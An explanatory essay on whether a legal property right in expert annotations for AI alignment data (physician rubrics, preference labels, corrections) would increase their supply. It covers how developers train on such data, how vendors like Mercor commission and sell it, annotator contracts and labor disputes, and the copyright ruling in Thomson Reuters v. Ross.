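# Whether property rights in expert annotations would increase high-quality alignment data

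## Expert annotations and the argument for owning them

An expert annotation is a qualified person's recorded judgment about an AI model's answer. For example, a physician might mark the better of two replies to a patient, or a programmer might rewrite the faulty half of a function. AI developers pay for these judgments and use them as alignment data, which is data for training or testing a model so that it behaves as its developers and users intend. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* distinguishes experts, such as doctors and lawyers, from the much larger group of general labelers, who mark up photographs or rate ordinary chat replies. The experts are a niche group, but they review a lot of material. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses for the company.

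Lawmakers could give the producers of these judgments a right to stop others from copying their work. Such a right might lead to more and better annotations, because producers could charge everyone who uses them. But it might also make existing annotations harder to obtain and combine, and leave the supply about the same.

### One question, three annotations

A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes writes that her doctor wants to start her on insulin. She is scared of needles, worries about low blood sugar, and asks what she should know. This example comes from Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to an open-source version of HealthBench, the medical test OpenAI built with 262 physicians. In the guide, a model gives a good reply, which I'll call answer A. Answer A explains why doctors prescribe insulin, when to check her blood sugar, and which symptoms to watch for. It also mentions that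 modern pens have very fine needles and refers her to her doctor for the dose. Suppose a second model writes answer B, which covers the reasons for insulin, blood sugar checks, and symptoms just as well but doesn't mention needles or her doctor.

A physician who reads two answers to a medical question and picks one has produced a preference label. The record includes the question, both answers and the choice, but usually not the reason. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 of these labels from 357 clinicians, who typed in their own medical questions, saw replies from two randomly chosen models, and chose one reply, a tie, or neither. The clinicians could add a reason in their own words, and did so 153 times.

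The physician grades an answer using a rubric, a written list of criteria with points. The points below come from the worked example, and the column for B follows from the assumption above.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why insulin is needed | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives safety monitoring instructions | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 | 6 | 0 |
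| Refers her to a clinician for dosing | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Is too technical | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 22 | 12 |

The score is the total divided by the positive points available, so A gets 22/22, or 1, and B gets 12/22, or about 0.55. If B had also invented a test result, it would have scored 4/22, or about 0.18. In HealthBench, physicians write the criteria and a language model, called the judge model, checks whether each answer meets them. This makes a rubric a different kind of asset from a preference label, which covers only two particular answers. The judge model can use the same rubric to grade any number of answers to a question, including answers from models that did not exist when the physician wrote it.

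The physician could also repair B by adding a sentence about pen needles and another about asking her doctor for the dose. This correction shows what was wrong with B and what it should have included. Many real corrections are cuts. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors who received model drafts of replies to patients changed 34 of 144, mostly by trimming them. One doctor cut a remark that drugs used in surgery might cause drowsiness. The 110 untouched drafts are harder to interpret, since a doctor may leave a sentence alone because it is right or because changing it is not worth the trouble.

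### How developers train on them

During training a model may produce millions of answers, far too many for physicians to read. Developers therefore use preference labels to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number for how good the answer is. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard link between these numbers and the labels, a formula for paired comparisons known as the Bradley-Terry model:

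$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(r(B)-r(A))}$$

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the exponent is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that a physician prefers A is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability.

Training fits the scores to the labels. For each pair, the developer computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the physician's choice. With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the penalty is about 0.31 if she chose A and about 1.31 if she chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average penalty over the whole dataset. The developer then has the language model write new answers, scores them with the reward model, and uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring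 answers more likely.

Direct preference optimization is a shorter route that skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. *MentalHospital* (2026), which describes a simulated psychiatric clinic for testing models, gives an example. Clinicians reviewed cases where an automatic evaluator had low confidence in its assessments, and the researchers turned the clinicians' judgments into triples of a case, a better assessment and a worse one.

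Rubrics can supply the reward directly. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write it as a weighted average,

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where w is the weight of a criterion and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. On the four positive criteria of the insulin question this is the sum that gave B its 0.55. In another version, which did better overall in their tests, the judge model reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating. The appeal of either lies in fields like medicine, where no program can check an answer the way a test suite checks code. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, adds that rubrics also help where such checks exist, because a correct final answer can rest on bad reasoning.

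In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains the language model to reproduce an expert's written correction piece by piece. The developer can also pair the correction with the original draft and use the pair as a preference label. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, fine-tuned three small models on 144,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians, then measured how closely the models' drafts matched replies written by paid clinicians. The average match in content rose from 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a clinician would still have rewritten most of each draft.

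The form of the annotation can matter a good deal. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model on HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others. It scored 20.4 percent when trained to imitate expert answers and 34.8 percent when trained on physicians' rubrics. Training on rubrics written by another model worked about as well, at 35.9 percent, when that other model was given a reference answer, and 32.0 percent when it was not. The trained model was small and the experiment dates from 2025, so the ranking may not carry over to the largest systems.

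### Three meanings of high quality

Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues point out in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (2025) that machine learning has no single definition of high-quality data. For expert annotations, quality includes at least accuracy, consistency between experts, and coverage of hard cases, and a dataset can do well on one and badly on another.

An annotation is accurate if its judgment is right. For example, a label favoring answer A is accurate if A is the safer and more useful reply for this patient. An expert can sincerely prefer A even when it isn't. When clinicians in *MedArena* explained their choices, about a third cited depth and detail, and only about a fifth cited accuracy or clinical validity.

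Consistency is the degree to which qualified people reach the same judgment on the same answer. It is easier to measure than accuracy because it requires only another grader, not knowledge of the correct judgment. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians split on 22.5 percent of cases. They mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones. The identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts, so strict or lenient individuals were not the main cause. Missing context in the question more than doubled the odds of a split, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect.

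Producers can make labels somewhat more consistent by collecting several judgments on each item. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early experiment with preference labels on summaries, the majority choice of three labelers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for single labelers. But agreement does not guarantee accuracy, since two doctors who learned the same outdated guideline can agree and both be wrong.

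Coverage is about which questions the dataset contains. Ten thousand accurate and consistent labels would teach a model very little if every model already answered the questions well. *Medmarks* (2026) describes separate HealthBench subsets for agreement and difficulty. The Consensus subset has 3,671 conversations, graded on 34 criteria that several physicians had validated. The Hard subset has 1,000 conversations, picked because the leading models at the time scored below 32 percent on them. Hard cases can also come from a different kind of user, such as clinicians. HealthBench Professional, one of the tests in *InclusionMed* (2026), has 525 cases based on their professional queries, and physicians wrote a separate rubric for each.

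### Wages, contracts and property

Suppose a vendor, a company that recruits annotators and sells their work to AI developers, pays the physician by the hour to write rubrics. Her wage alone gives her no say over what happens to the rubrics afterwards and no share of later sales.

The vendor sells the rubrics to a developer under a contract that forbids passing them on. Lambert notes that vendors' default contracts often prohibit customers from openly releasing what they have bought. If the developer publishes the rubrics anyway, the vendor can sue it for breach. But the contract does not bind a second developer who downloads the published file, because that developer never signed it. The vendor would need some other legal ground to stop the second developer.

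A property right would give the vendor grounds to demand that the second developer stop using the file or pay for it, because a right to exclude binds everyone, including strangers. The European Union has had a right of this kind for databases since 1996. A property right in annotations also needs an owner, who might be the physician, the vendor or the developer who ordered the work, so the person who earns the wage may not hold the right.

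Economists call a good nonrival if many people can use it at once without using it up, and excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. The physician's hour is rival because she cannot spend it on two clients, but the rubric she writes in that hour can train fifty models as easily as one. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, call data nonrival in principle and only partly excludable, since a holder can restrict access but anyone who gets in can easily make a copy. Selling data makes exclusion harder, because a buyer cannot judge a dataset's quality without looking at it, and a buyer who can look at it may be able to copy it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also note an exception to nonrivalry: a test question that leaks into training data becomes much less useful as a test, so one party's use of some annotations does make them less useful to others.

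### The incentive argument

The case for a property right in expert annotations resembles the familiar case for patents and copyright. It has six premises:

1. Expert annotation is costly to make and cheap to copy.
2. Present law leaves it open to copying.
3. Producers therefore make fewer datasets than buyers would jointly pay for.
4. A property right would raise the returns on making datasets, and producers would respond by making more of them.
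5. The added data would be of high quality.
6. The gain from the added data would exceed the loss from the reuse that the right blocks.

An invented example shows how the first four fit together. Suppose a set of graded answers in cardiology costs $1 million to make, and five developers would each gain $300,000 from having it. Together they would pay up to $1.5 million, so the dataset is worth making. But if four of them can copy it once the fifth has bought it, the producer can count on only $300,000. The producer foresees this and doesn't hire the cardiologists. With a right to exclude, it could license the data to all five at $250,000 each, take in $1.25 million, and make the dataset. The example leaves out a buyer who orders the data in advance and pays the full cost alone, and it assumes that copying is what keeps the price down.

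Premise 5 is about what the extra money buys. More datasets could mean more accurate judgments, closer agreement among annotators, harder cases, or just more of the same kind of data. The premise rests on the idea that better pay brings better work. Santy and colleagues think this idea underlies most paid data collection, but they dispute it.

The last premise is that datasets made only because of the right would be worth more than all the uses it would prevent. A university group with $20,000 to spend could not afford a $250,000 licence for the cardiology data, even though its use would have cost the producer nothing. The right would also cover datasets that producers would have made anyway, where lost uses would bring no new data in return. A researcher who wanted to merge ten such datasets into one broad test would need permission from ten owners, any of whom could refuse.

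## How AI developers buy expert judgments

In the cardiology example, the producer hired its doctors first and looked for buyers afterwards. In much of the real trade in expert annotations, a developer first decides what it needs, a vendor then finds people who can write it, and the developer pays as the work comes in. Data made this way is commissioned. Licensed data already exists when the buyer arrives, and its holder can license it to one buyer or many. A producer with a paying customer before work starts has much less to fear from copying, so it matters how much of the trade is in commissioned data and how much is in licensed data.

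### From order to delivery

According to Contrary Research, which profiles technology companies for investors, the usual reason developers go to a vendor instead of recruiting physicians and lawyers themselves is that they need thousands of specialists, and ordinary recruiting firms take months to find them. Mercor, a San Francisco vendor founded in 2023, describes the steps of an order in an undated customer guide. The guide is old, written when Mercor had about 300,000 people in its talent pool, but more recent job listings show much the same process.

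The developer and the vendor first agree on the subject, the amount of data and what the data is meant to improve. Mercor then charges a flat percentage of the annotators' hourly pay. Other vendors quote a price per task, which Mercor says gives them a reason to hide how long annotators worked and who they were. Mercor competes with these vendors, but the incentive it describes is real.

Recruitment comes next. Mercor considers interviews, work history, degrees, published code and academic citations, and shows the customer the profile of everyone it selects. Software now does some of the interviewing. Handshake's *Terms of Service* (2025) cover a tool that asks candidates about their professional experience. Passing an interview improves an applicant's odds of being matched with a project but doesn't guarantee work, according to Mercor's job listing *Intellectual Property Expert*.

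Someone also has to turn the developer's wishes into instructions. Mercor has advertised for staff to rewrite unclear guidelines and rubrics, and to build tests of whether a contractor is ready for a type of project. The experts then do the work, which can be elaborate. In another listing, *Contract Lawyer*, Mercor asks American lawyers to create realistic commercial contracts, mark them up as a senior lawyer would, and write the criteria for grading an AI system's review of a contract, so one project yields both corrections and rubrics. Handshake asks academics to write questions in their own field, compare AI answers and correct them with citations.

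Reviewers check the work as it arrives. Mercor tracks quality, volume and cost for each annotator, drops those who underperform, and says it can bring in replacements within hours or days. Handshake's *Original Work and Prohibition on Usage of LLMs Policy* requires contractors to keep their drafts and notes for at least 90 days. If Handshake concludes that a language model wrote the work, it rejects the work and pays nothing for it or for the time spent on it.

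Under its *Annotator Master Services Agreement*, Claru AI, a vendor owned by the AI company Reka, has 30 days to accept a piece of work or ask for changes. If it asks for changes, the annotator has five days to make them. Claru can pay as late as 60 days after acceptance, so an annotator may wait 90 days for payment even when the work passes at the first attempt. Mercor, by contrast, promises weekly payment in its listings.

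In a hypothetical order, a developer asks a vendor for 2,000 rubrics for questions about diabetes. Each rubric takes a physician one hour at $150 an hour, so the physicians cost $300,000. The vendor adds 50 percent for recruiting, instructions and review, and charges the developer $450,000, or $225 per rubric.

### The vendors and what they pay

Mercor has the most detailed recent figures of any vendor. It raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that the company's annualized revenue passed $2 billion in June. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so Mercor took in about $167 million that month.

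Mercor's revenue for the whole half-year was lower than this rate suggests. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays what The Information found in a Mercor financial document. Revenue from January to June 2026 was $614 million, an average of about $102 million a month and more than Mercor earned in all of 2025. About 91 percent came from companies that build large general-purpose models. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, the same split as in the diabetes order.

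On these figures, Mercor paid out about $409 million over 181 days (two-thirds of $614 million), or roughly $2.3 million a day. If the share was the same in June, payouts that month were closer to $3.7 million a day.

Mercor's chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that more than five million experts in the company's network are "getting paid to train frontier AI models". If five million people had shared $409 million equally, each would have received about $82 in six months. At $100 an hour, the same sum would pay for about four million hours, or fewer than 16,000 people working ten hours a week for six months. The five million figure is therefore probably closer to the number of people Mercor could call on than the number who work regularly.

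Surge AI, a rival that has never taken outside investment, worked with about one million annotators in 2025, according to an encyclopedia entry on the company. Reported valuations ranged from $15 billion to $25 billion. The best available indication of its revenue is a July 2025 profile in the magazine *Inc.* headlined "Bootstrapped to $1 Billion", which is listed in another copy of the entry. Scale AI is older and became known for large-scale data labeling. Meta bought a 49 percent stake in it for $14.3 billion in June 2025, valuing the company at $29 billion, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. Scale AI and Handshake, which grew out of a careers network for students, are both privately held, and recent revenue figures for them are harder to find.

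Advertised pay varies widely by profession and project. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026, which is near the top of the range. Mercor's *Commercial Lawyer* offered $110 to $150 an hour for work on contracts, and Scale AI's *PhD Data Partner Contract*, an undated advertisement, offered $50 an hour to people with doctorates. *Mercor Wants to Buy Your Old Work to Train AI*, a digest of a *Wall Street Journal* report, puts pay for Mercor's contractors at $45 to $250 an hour and reports that Mercor has begun offering to buy documents they produced in earlier jobs.

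These rates support the first half of premise 1, that expert annotation is costly to produce. Most of the cost is the expert's time. The wages come out of the customer's payments for current orders, so the experts do not have to wait for the data to earn money on a wider market.

### Who owns the finished work

An expert who writes a rubric for a vendor usually gives up all rights in it. Under Claru AI's unusually explicit contract, the annotator assigns to the company all rights in the "work product", which includes annotations, labels, analyses and any accompanying notes. The assignment takes effect when the annotator creates the work, even though the company may take a month to decide whether to accept it.

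Because payment depends on acceptance but ownership doesn't, the contract, read literally, lets Claru AI keep work that it has rejected and never paid for. A rule that rights transfer only on payment would address this risk to the annotator. A right against copying by strangers would not, because the risk comes from the customer.

The assignment covers all rights "whether existing now or in the future, whether statutory or common law", anywhere in the world. If a legislature later created a property right in annotations and gave it to the person who made the judgment, the right would pass to Claru AI as soon as the physician wrote the rubric, unless the statute made it impossible to sign away. The physician also waives any claim to credit as the author, promises not to contest the company's ownership, and accepts that she has no interest in models trained on her work.

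Claru AI's contract also bars annotators from using what they learned on the platform to write similar guidelines or to advise others on good labeling practice. The company treats its annotation guidelines and quality measures as trade secrets, which are valuable information that the law protects only while the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Other vendors reach similar results through different terms. Mercor has contractors sign terms of work and a Confidential Information and Inventions Assignment Agreement. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, rights pass directly to the customer. Its *Participation Agreement* classes the work as "made for hire", a category of American copyright law in which the hiring party counts as the author. The worker assigns any rights outside that category without further compensation.

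Experts could in principle bargain directly with developers instead of going through a vendor. But Mercor's *Terms of service*, an older set of terms for workers, barred them from taking a job with any client Mercor had introduced until two years after they left Mercor, unless Mercor agreed in writing. It also allowed them to discuss pay only through Mercor's platform.

The contract between the vendor and the developer then determines who holds the rights. Under Scale AI's *Scale Main Services Agreement* (2024), the customer owns the output but may not resell it to an unaffiliated company, and may publish it only with Scale AI's written consent. A developer that owns its physicians' rubrics would therefore still need the vendor's permission to release them to other researchers. Scale AI may use the customer's material and the output to improve its own products, including machine learning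 models. A separately signed contract replaces these standard terms, which were last updated in February 2024, and the largest developers have probably negotiated one.

So being named the owner in these contracts doesn't determine what a party can do with the data. A developer may own a rubric but be unable to publish it, while the vendor that supplied it can still learn from it. A new property right would not change this, because the parties would still divide up the uses by contract, starting from the same bargaining positions.

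### Unpaid hours and projects that stop

The experts' complaints are mostly about employment. Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* describes two class actions that the firm filed in the California Superior Court in San Francisco, one against Scale AI and its subsidiaries in December 2024 and one against Surge AI in May 2025. Both suits allege that the companies deliberately misclassified employees as independent contractors and failed to pay minimum wages, overtime, training time and business expenses.

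Much depends on California's "ABC test", which presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company proves three things:

- the worker is free from the company's control in doing the work;
- the work is outside the usual course of the company's business;
- the worker has an independently established trade of the same kind.

A company whose business is selling annotations may struggle to show that annotating is outside its usual business. It could reply that it runs a marketplace and only introduces customers to specialists. The evidence on control is mixed. Handshake's academics set their own schedules, typically working 5 to 20 hours a week, and a practicing physician plainly has her own trade. But vendors also write detailed instructions, monitor each person's output and remove people whose scores fall.

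Other disputes may never reach a public court. Handshake's terms for its interview tool require private arbitration for most claims, rule out class actions and set a one-year filing deadline. A candidate can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of first accepting the terms.

Contractors' work can also end unexpectedly. Handshake warns its contractors that projects may start, pause or end as its partner labs' needs change, sometimes at short notice, and recommends that they start work as soon as they join a project. Its projects run from two weeks to three months or more. Mercor's listings also allow it to extend a project, shorten it or end it early. Annotators on Data Annotation, a platform that reporters have linked to Surge AI, have complained that the platform cancelled their accounts without explanation.

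Unpaid time lowers the effective hourly wage. If a physician does 20 paid hours at $150 after five unpaid hours of training, she averages $120 an hour. A vendor that wants more physicians could pay them for the training. A right to stop others from copying annotations wouldn't require the vendor to do so, and the vendor would own that right after the assignment. At most, the right could raise wages indirectly, if it raised vendors' revenue and vendors had to compete for scarce experts.

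### Custom orders and ready-made datasets

Vendors often serve rival developers. Mercor's *Frontier data for frontier AI* advertises that the top five AI labs use the company, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that it wants Chinese model developers as clients too. But a vendor with many customers may still deliver each custom dataset to only one of them.

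Market data can obscure whether a vendor works for several developers or sells the same work to all of them. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list 24 major data deals from 2020 to 2025 and mark Mercor as non-exclusive, with "multiple AI labs" as the buyer. That entry describes Mercor's whole business, so it does not establish that Mercor sells the rubrics one developer ordered to another. That would depend on the contract for each order.

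Mercor sells some datasets more than once. Its *Off-the-shelf data* catalog has more than 50,000 ready-made tasks, which the company describes as "the same datasets used by the world's top AI labs". One collection has 2,620 tasks in professional work, including 830 in finance, 530 in law and 250 in medicine. The datasets may include expert-written questions, rubrics and model solutions. A buyer can receive samples the same day, license a dataset immediately, and commission an extension in its own field.

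The samples give a buyer some idea of the dataset's quality without letting them copy most of it. Mercor already runs this catalog without a special right in annotations, but that doesn't show how much larger the catalog would be with one.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas distinguish five ways of paying for data. A buyer may pay per unit, as Microsoft did when it paid the publisher HarperCollins $5,000 a book. It may pay a fixed fee for access to a whole collection, as Google does with Reddit for about $60 million a year. It may pay another company to clean or label data the buyer already has. It may commission new data, usually at the expert's hourly rate plus the vendor's markup. Or it may pay implicitly, by giving people a free or cheap service in return for rights over what they type into it. Free public datasets compete with all five and help to hold prices down.

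Most of the licences in the survey are non-exclusive. One exception is News Corp's sale of its news archive to OpenAI for more than $250 million over five years. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that exclusive licences cost more. A developer may therefore pay extra to keep data from its rivals, while the seller gives up the chance to sell it again.

The survey's best-known result is that only 7 of the 24 deals paid the people who created the data. Both researchers work at Open Data Labs, an organization concerned with data ownership, so they had a reason to ask this question. They mark only about half of the other 17 deals as paying creators nothing, and most of the rest as unclear, partial, variable or not applicable. One of the 17 is the purchase of a whole software company, Informatica. They built the list from public announcements, company filings and press reports, but most data deals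 stay private.

The result is even less informative about expert annotation, because most of the 24 deals concern news, music, film and images. Mercor is counted among the deals that pay creators because it pays experts by the hour. A journalist whose newspaper licenses its archive may get nothing from the sale. A physician who writes rubrics for a commissioned project gets her wage, but typically no share if the vendor licenses them again. Neither has a claim on later sales, but only the journalist's work existed before an AI developer sought to buy it.

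### What advance payment does to the argument

If a rival copied the 2,000 diabetes rubrics a year after the developer bought them for $450,000, the physicians would keep their $300,000 and the vendor would keep its $150,000. Neither was counting on a second sale, so neither would have turned the order down for fear of copying. Premise 1 is still true of these rubrics, but premise 3, that copying leads producers to make too few datasets, doesn't follow.

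Experts may be paid after the customer has seen their work, as Claru AI's timetable shows. The customer's promise to pay for acceptable work protects them, and that promise can be enforced under a contract without a property right that binds third parties.

The risk of copying could still deter the developer from ordering. Say the rubrics are worth $600,000 to it if no rival has them and $400,000 if every rival does. If the price is $450,000 and the developer is certain the rubrics will leak, it won't order them. Stronger protection would then lead to new data, even though the data is commissioned. But this applies only when the data's value depends heavily on rivals not having it and the developer expects secrecy to fail. A developer can train on rubrics without showing them to anyone, so secrecy can protect it in a way that it can't protect a book publisher.

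Commissioning also fails when no buyer wants the data enough to order it alone, as with the five developers and the cardiology dataset. They could share the cost, or a vendor could make the dataset at its own risk and license it to all five. A vendor that did this would need a way to keep the other four from using the first buyer's copy instead of buying a license. A new property right would matter mainly for data that vendors make on speculation or intend to sell several times.

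No one appears to have published how much of the market is catalog sales rather than custom orders. Mercor breaks down its revenue by type of customer, which doesn't separate the two because a lab can buy both. A rough calculation gives some idea of the catalog's size. If each of its 50,000 tasks took five to ten hours of expert time at $100 an hour, the experts' work cost $25 million to $50 million, or between 11 and 22 days of Mercor's average payouts in the first half of 2026. The hours are a guess, and at 40 hours a task the total would be $200 million, or about three months of payouts.

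Sales could be much larger than these costs because vendors can sell each dataset repeatedly. If five buyers each paid the full cost of a catalog that took $50 million to produce, sales would total $250 million. So catalog data might be a small share of what experts are paid to write but a considerable share of vendors' revenue.

Chegg, a homework-help company, licensed its library of expert-written questions and answers to several AI companies for $11 million in the first half of 2025, according to the survey by Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. They put Mercor's annualized revenue that year at about $450 million, or $225 million for half a year, which is about twenty times Chegg's licensing income. Two companies are too few to represent the market, but the gap fits the impression that most of the money goes to commissioned work. Chegg also built its library for students, before AI developers wanted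 it, so the licence fees can't have been the reason for writing it.

The balance may change as vendors find other customers. Mercor has told investors that model developers will account for less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with most of the rest coming from start-ups and large companies. Riley reports that Mercor builds each corporate customer a custom benchmark based on the customer's own standards. A test of whether an AI agent follows one bank's approval rules is worth little to another bank with different rules, so a property right against copying it would matter less. But these customers might prefer a cheap ready-made dataset on general accounting to an expensive custom one. If many of them do, vendors will make more data at their own risk, and the case for protecting it will be stronger.

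## What copyright protects in expert annotations

A vendor that writes rubrics at its own risk may already have a property right in them. Copyright binds even people who have no contract with the vendor, and in the United States it arises as soon as someone writes an original work down. Premise 2 of the incentive argument is that present law leaves expert annotations open to copying. Whether that is true under American copyright law depends mostly on how much of her judgment the expert put into words.

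### Originality, facts and merger

Copyright covers only original works. The leading case on what that means is *Feist v. Rural*, a dispute over telephone listings that the Supreme Court decided in 1991. Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, an opinion on AI training discussed below, applies the *Feist* test. The author must have created the work independently and with "some minimal degree of creativity". The threshold is extremely low, but effort doesn't count toward it. A hospital could spend $1 million measuring patients' blood sugar and have no copyright in the individual readings. (The European database right, by contrast, protects investment.)

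Copyright doesn't cover facts or ideas, only the way someone expresses them. If a physician writes that modern insulin pens have very fine needles, anyone may repeat the fact in their own words. A collection of facts can be original if the compiler made creative choices about what to include and how to arrange it. Copyright then protects those choices, but anyone may still use the facts.

When an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, courts refuse to protect any of them, because copyrights in all of them would amount to a copyright in the idea. Lawyers call this the merger doctrine. For example, there are very few ways to record that a patient's blood sugar was 180, but hundreds of ways to explain why a doctor prescribes insulin.

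Even when copyright applies, the fair use defense allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh at least four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. The first and fourth usually matter most.

### How Ross got its training data

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* was the first copyright dispute over AI training to reach a US appeals court, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). It is unusually relevant to expert annotation because the training data consisted of passages that lawyers had graded.

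Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service that publishes judicial opinions, which anyone may copy. Westlaw's editors add headnotes, short statements of the points of law in each opinion. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the editors' instructions are to keep a headnote to 800 characters where possible and generally follow the language of the opinion they are summarizing, but add enough context for someone who hasn't read it. Clicking a headnote takes the user to the passage it came from.

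Ross Intelligence wanted to build a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from about ten million opinions. It asked to license Westlaw's content to train the search engine, but Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, refused because Ross was a competitor.

Ross then bought its training data from a contractor, LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos with the help of a subcontractor. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, labeled great, good, topical or irrelevant depending on whether they answered the question completely, mostly, somewhat or not at all. Ross commissioned these graded answers much as a model developer might order rubrics from a vendor today.

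The memo writers used Westlaw headnotes to frame their questions. LegalEase's guide told them not to just copy and paste, but many questions stayed very close to the headnotes. The real examples are sealed, so Bibas invented one. His headnote is a statement that originality, for copyright purposes, means independent creation with some minimal degree of creativity, and the memo writer turns it into a question with almost no other changes.

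Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020 and eventually accused it of infringing 21,787 headnotes and Westlaw's system for sorting cases by topic. Citing the cost of the lawsuit, Ross shut down its platform in 2021, two years before the court first ruled on the copyright claims.

Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge in Delaware, left most of the dispute to a jury in 2023, then changed his mind. In February 2025 he ruled on 2,830 headnotes after comparing each one with the memo question and the underlying opinion. For 2,243 of them, the question followed the headnote so closely, and the opinion so little, that he thought no reasonable jury could find that Ross had not infringed. He left the rest for trial, along with whether some of the copyrights had expired. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, affirmed his ruling on September 29, 2026.

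### Why the headnotes were original

Bibas held that the headnotes were an original compilation, because Thomson Reuters had chosen and arranged them, and that each headnote was also an original work by itself. He compared the editor to a sculptor who makes a statue by deciding which marble to cut away. On this view, even a headnote that quotes an opinion word for word is original, because the editor decided which words mattered. Bibas rejected Ross's merger argument in one sentence, saying that there are many ways to express a point of law.

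The appeals court agreed that the headnotes showed a creative spark, but did not go as far as the marble argument. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's account of the decision, the judges relied on the editors' choices about which points of law mattered and how to say them. They left open whether a verbatim headnote would qualify, since none of the 2,243 was verbatim.

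That open question matters for annotations because a physician who marks answer A as better than answer B, like the editor of a verbatim headnote, contributes a choice but no words of her own.

Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that supports authors who want their work to circulate widely, thinks both courts were too generous. Its *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), a response to the trial ruling, argues that it is nearly impossible to find creativity in any individual headnote in the public record. It describes the headnotes as verbatim copying with some basic paraphrase, and says Bibas misunderstood merger. After the appeal, its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) repeats the complaint about merger and calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

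The merger objection has some force. Almost any sentence can be reworded, so if a few synonyms were enough to defeat merger, the doctrine would hardly ever apply. Westlaw's editors also have to be accurate and stay close to the court's language, which rules out most alternatives. But an editor still decides which points in a long opinion deserve a headnote and how much of the facts to include, and two good editors could decide differently. The objection is therefore stronger against protecting a single sentence than against protecting the whole collection. The same applies to rubrics, because each short criterion leaves little choice of wording, but the writer has more choice about which criteria to include.

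### How the judges weighed fair use

Ross's best argument about the purpose of its use was that its customers never saw a headnote. Ross had converted the text into numerical data, and its search engine returned only passages from public judicial opinions. Courts had allowed this kind of intermediate copying in software cases. Bibas answered that those copiers had needed to copy code to reach the unprotected ideas inside it or to make programs work together, while Ross had no such need. He counted this factor against Ross because it was a business that used the headnotes to build a competing research tool.

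Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, points to a gap in this reasoning. Courts had also allowed intermediate copying of ordinary text, notably when Google scanned whole libraries to build a search tool. Bibas came closest to distinguishing such cases when he noted that Ross's product did much the same job as Westlaw. According to Brinsa, the appeals court addressed the Google case directly. It reasoned that Google's search tool served a different purpose from reading and could lead readers to buy the books, while Ross hoped to replace Westlaw. The judges called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best". They also wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Ross could have written its questions from the ten million free opinions, but used headnotes because they were quicker.

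The second factor, the nature of the original, favored Ross in both courts, though only slightly on appeal. Headnotes are largely factual and take less creativity than a novel.

The two courts differed on the amount taken. Bibas gave this factor to Ross because the public never received any headnotes. The appeals court asked whether Ross had taken more than it needed, and found that it had. Ross pointed out that it had used only 0.08 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. (That is about 22,000, so the figure must refer to all the headnotes in dispute, not just the 2,243.) But the court treated each headnote as a complete work. The appeals court's approach is worse for AI developers, because a company that trains on copied rubrics in private shows them to nobody and would nearly always win this factor under Bibas's approach.

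Under the fourth factor, Bibas considered both the market for legal research platforms, where Ross wanted to take Westlaw's customers, and the market for data to train legal AI systems. For him, harm to a potential market was enough, and Ross had the burden of disproving it, so it didn't matter whether Thomson Reuters had ever sold or used its headnotes as training data.

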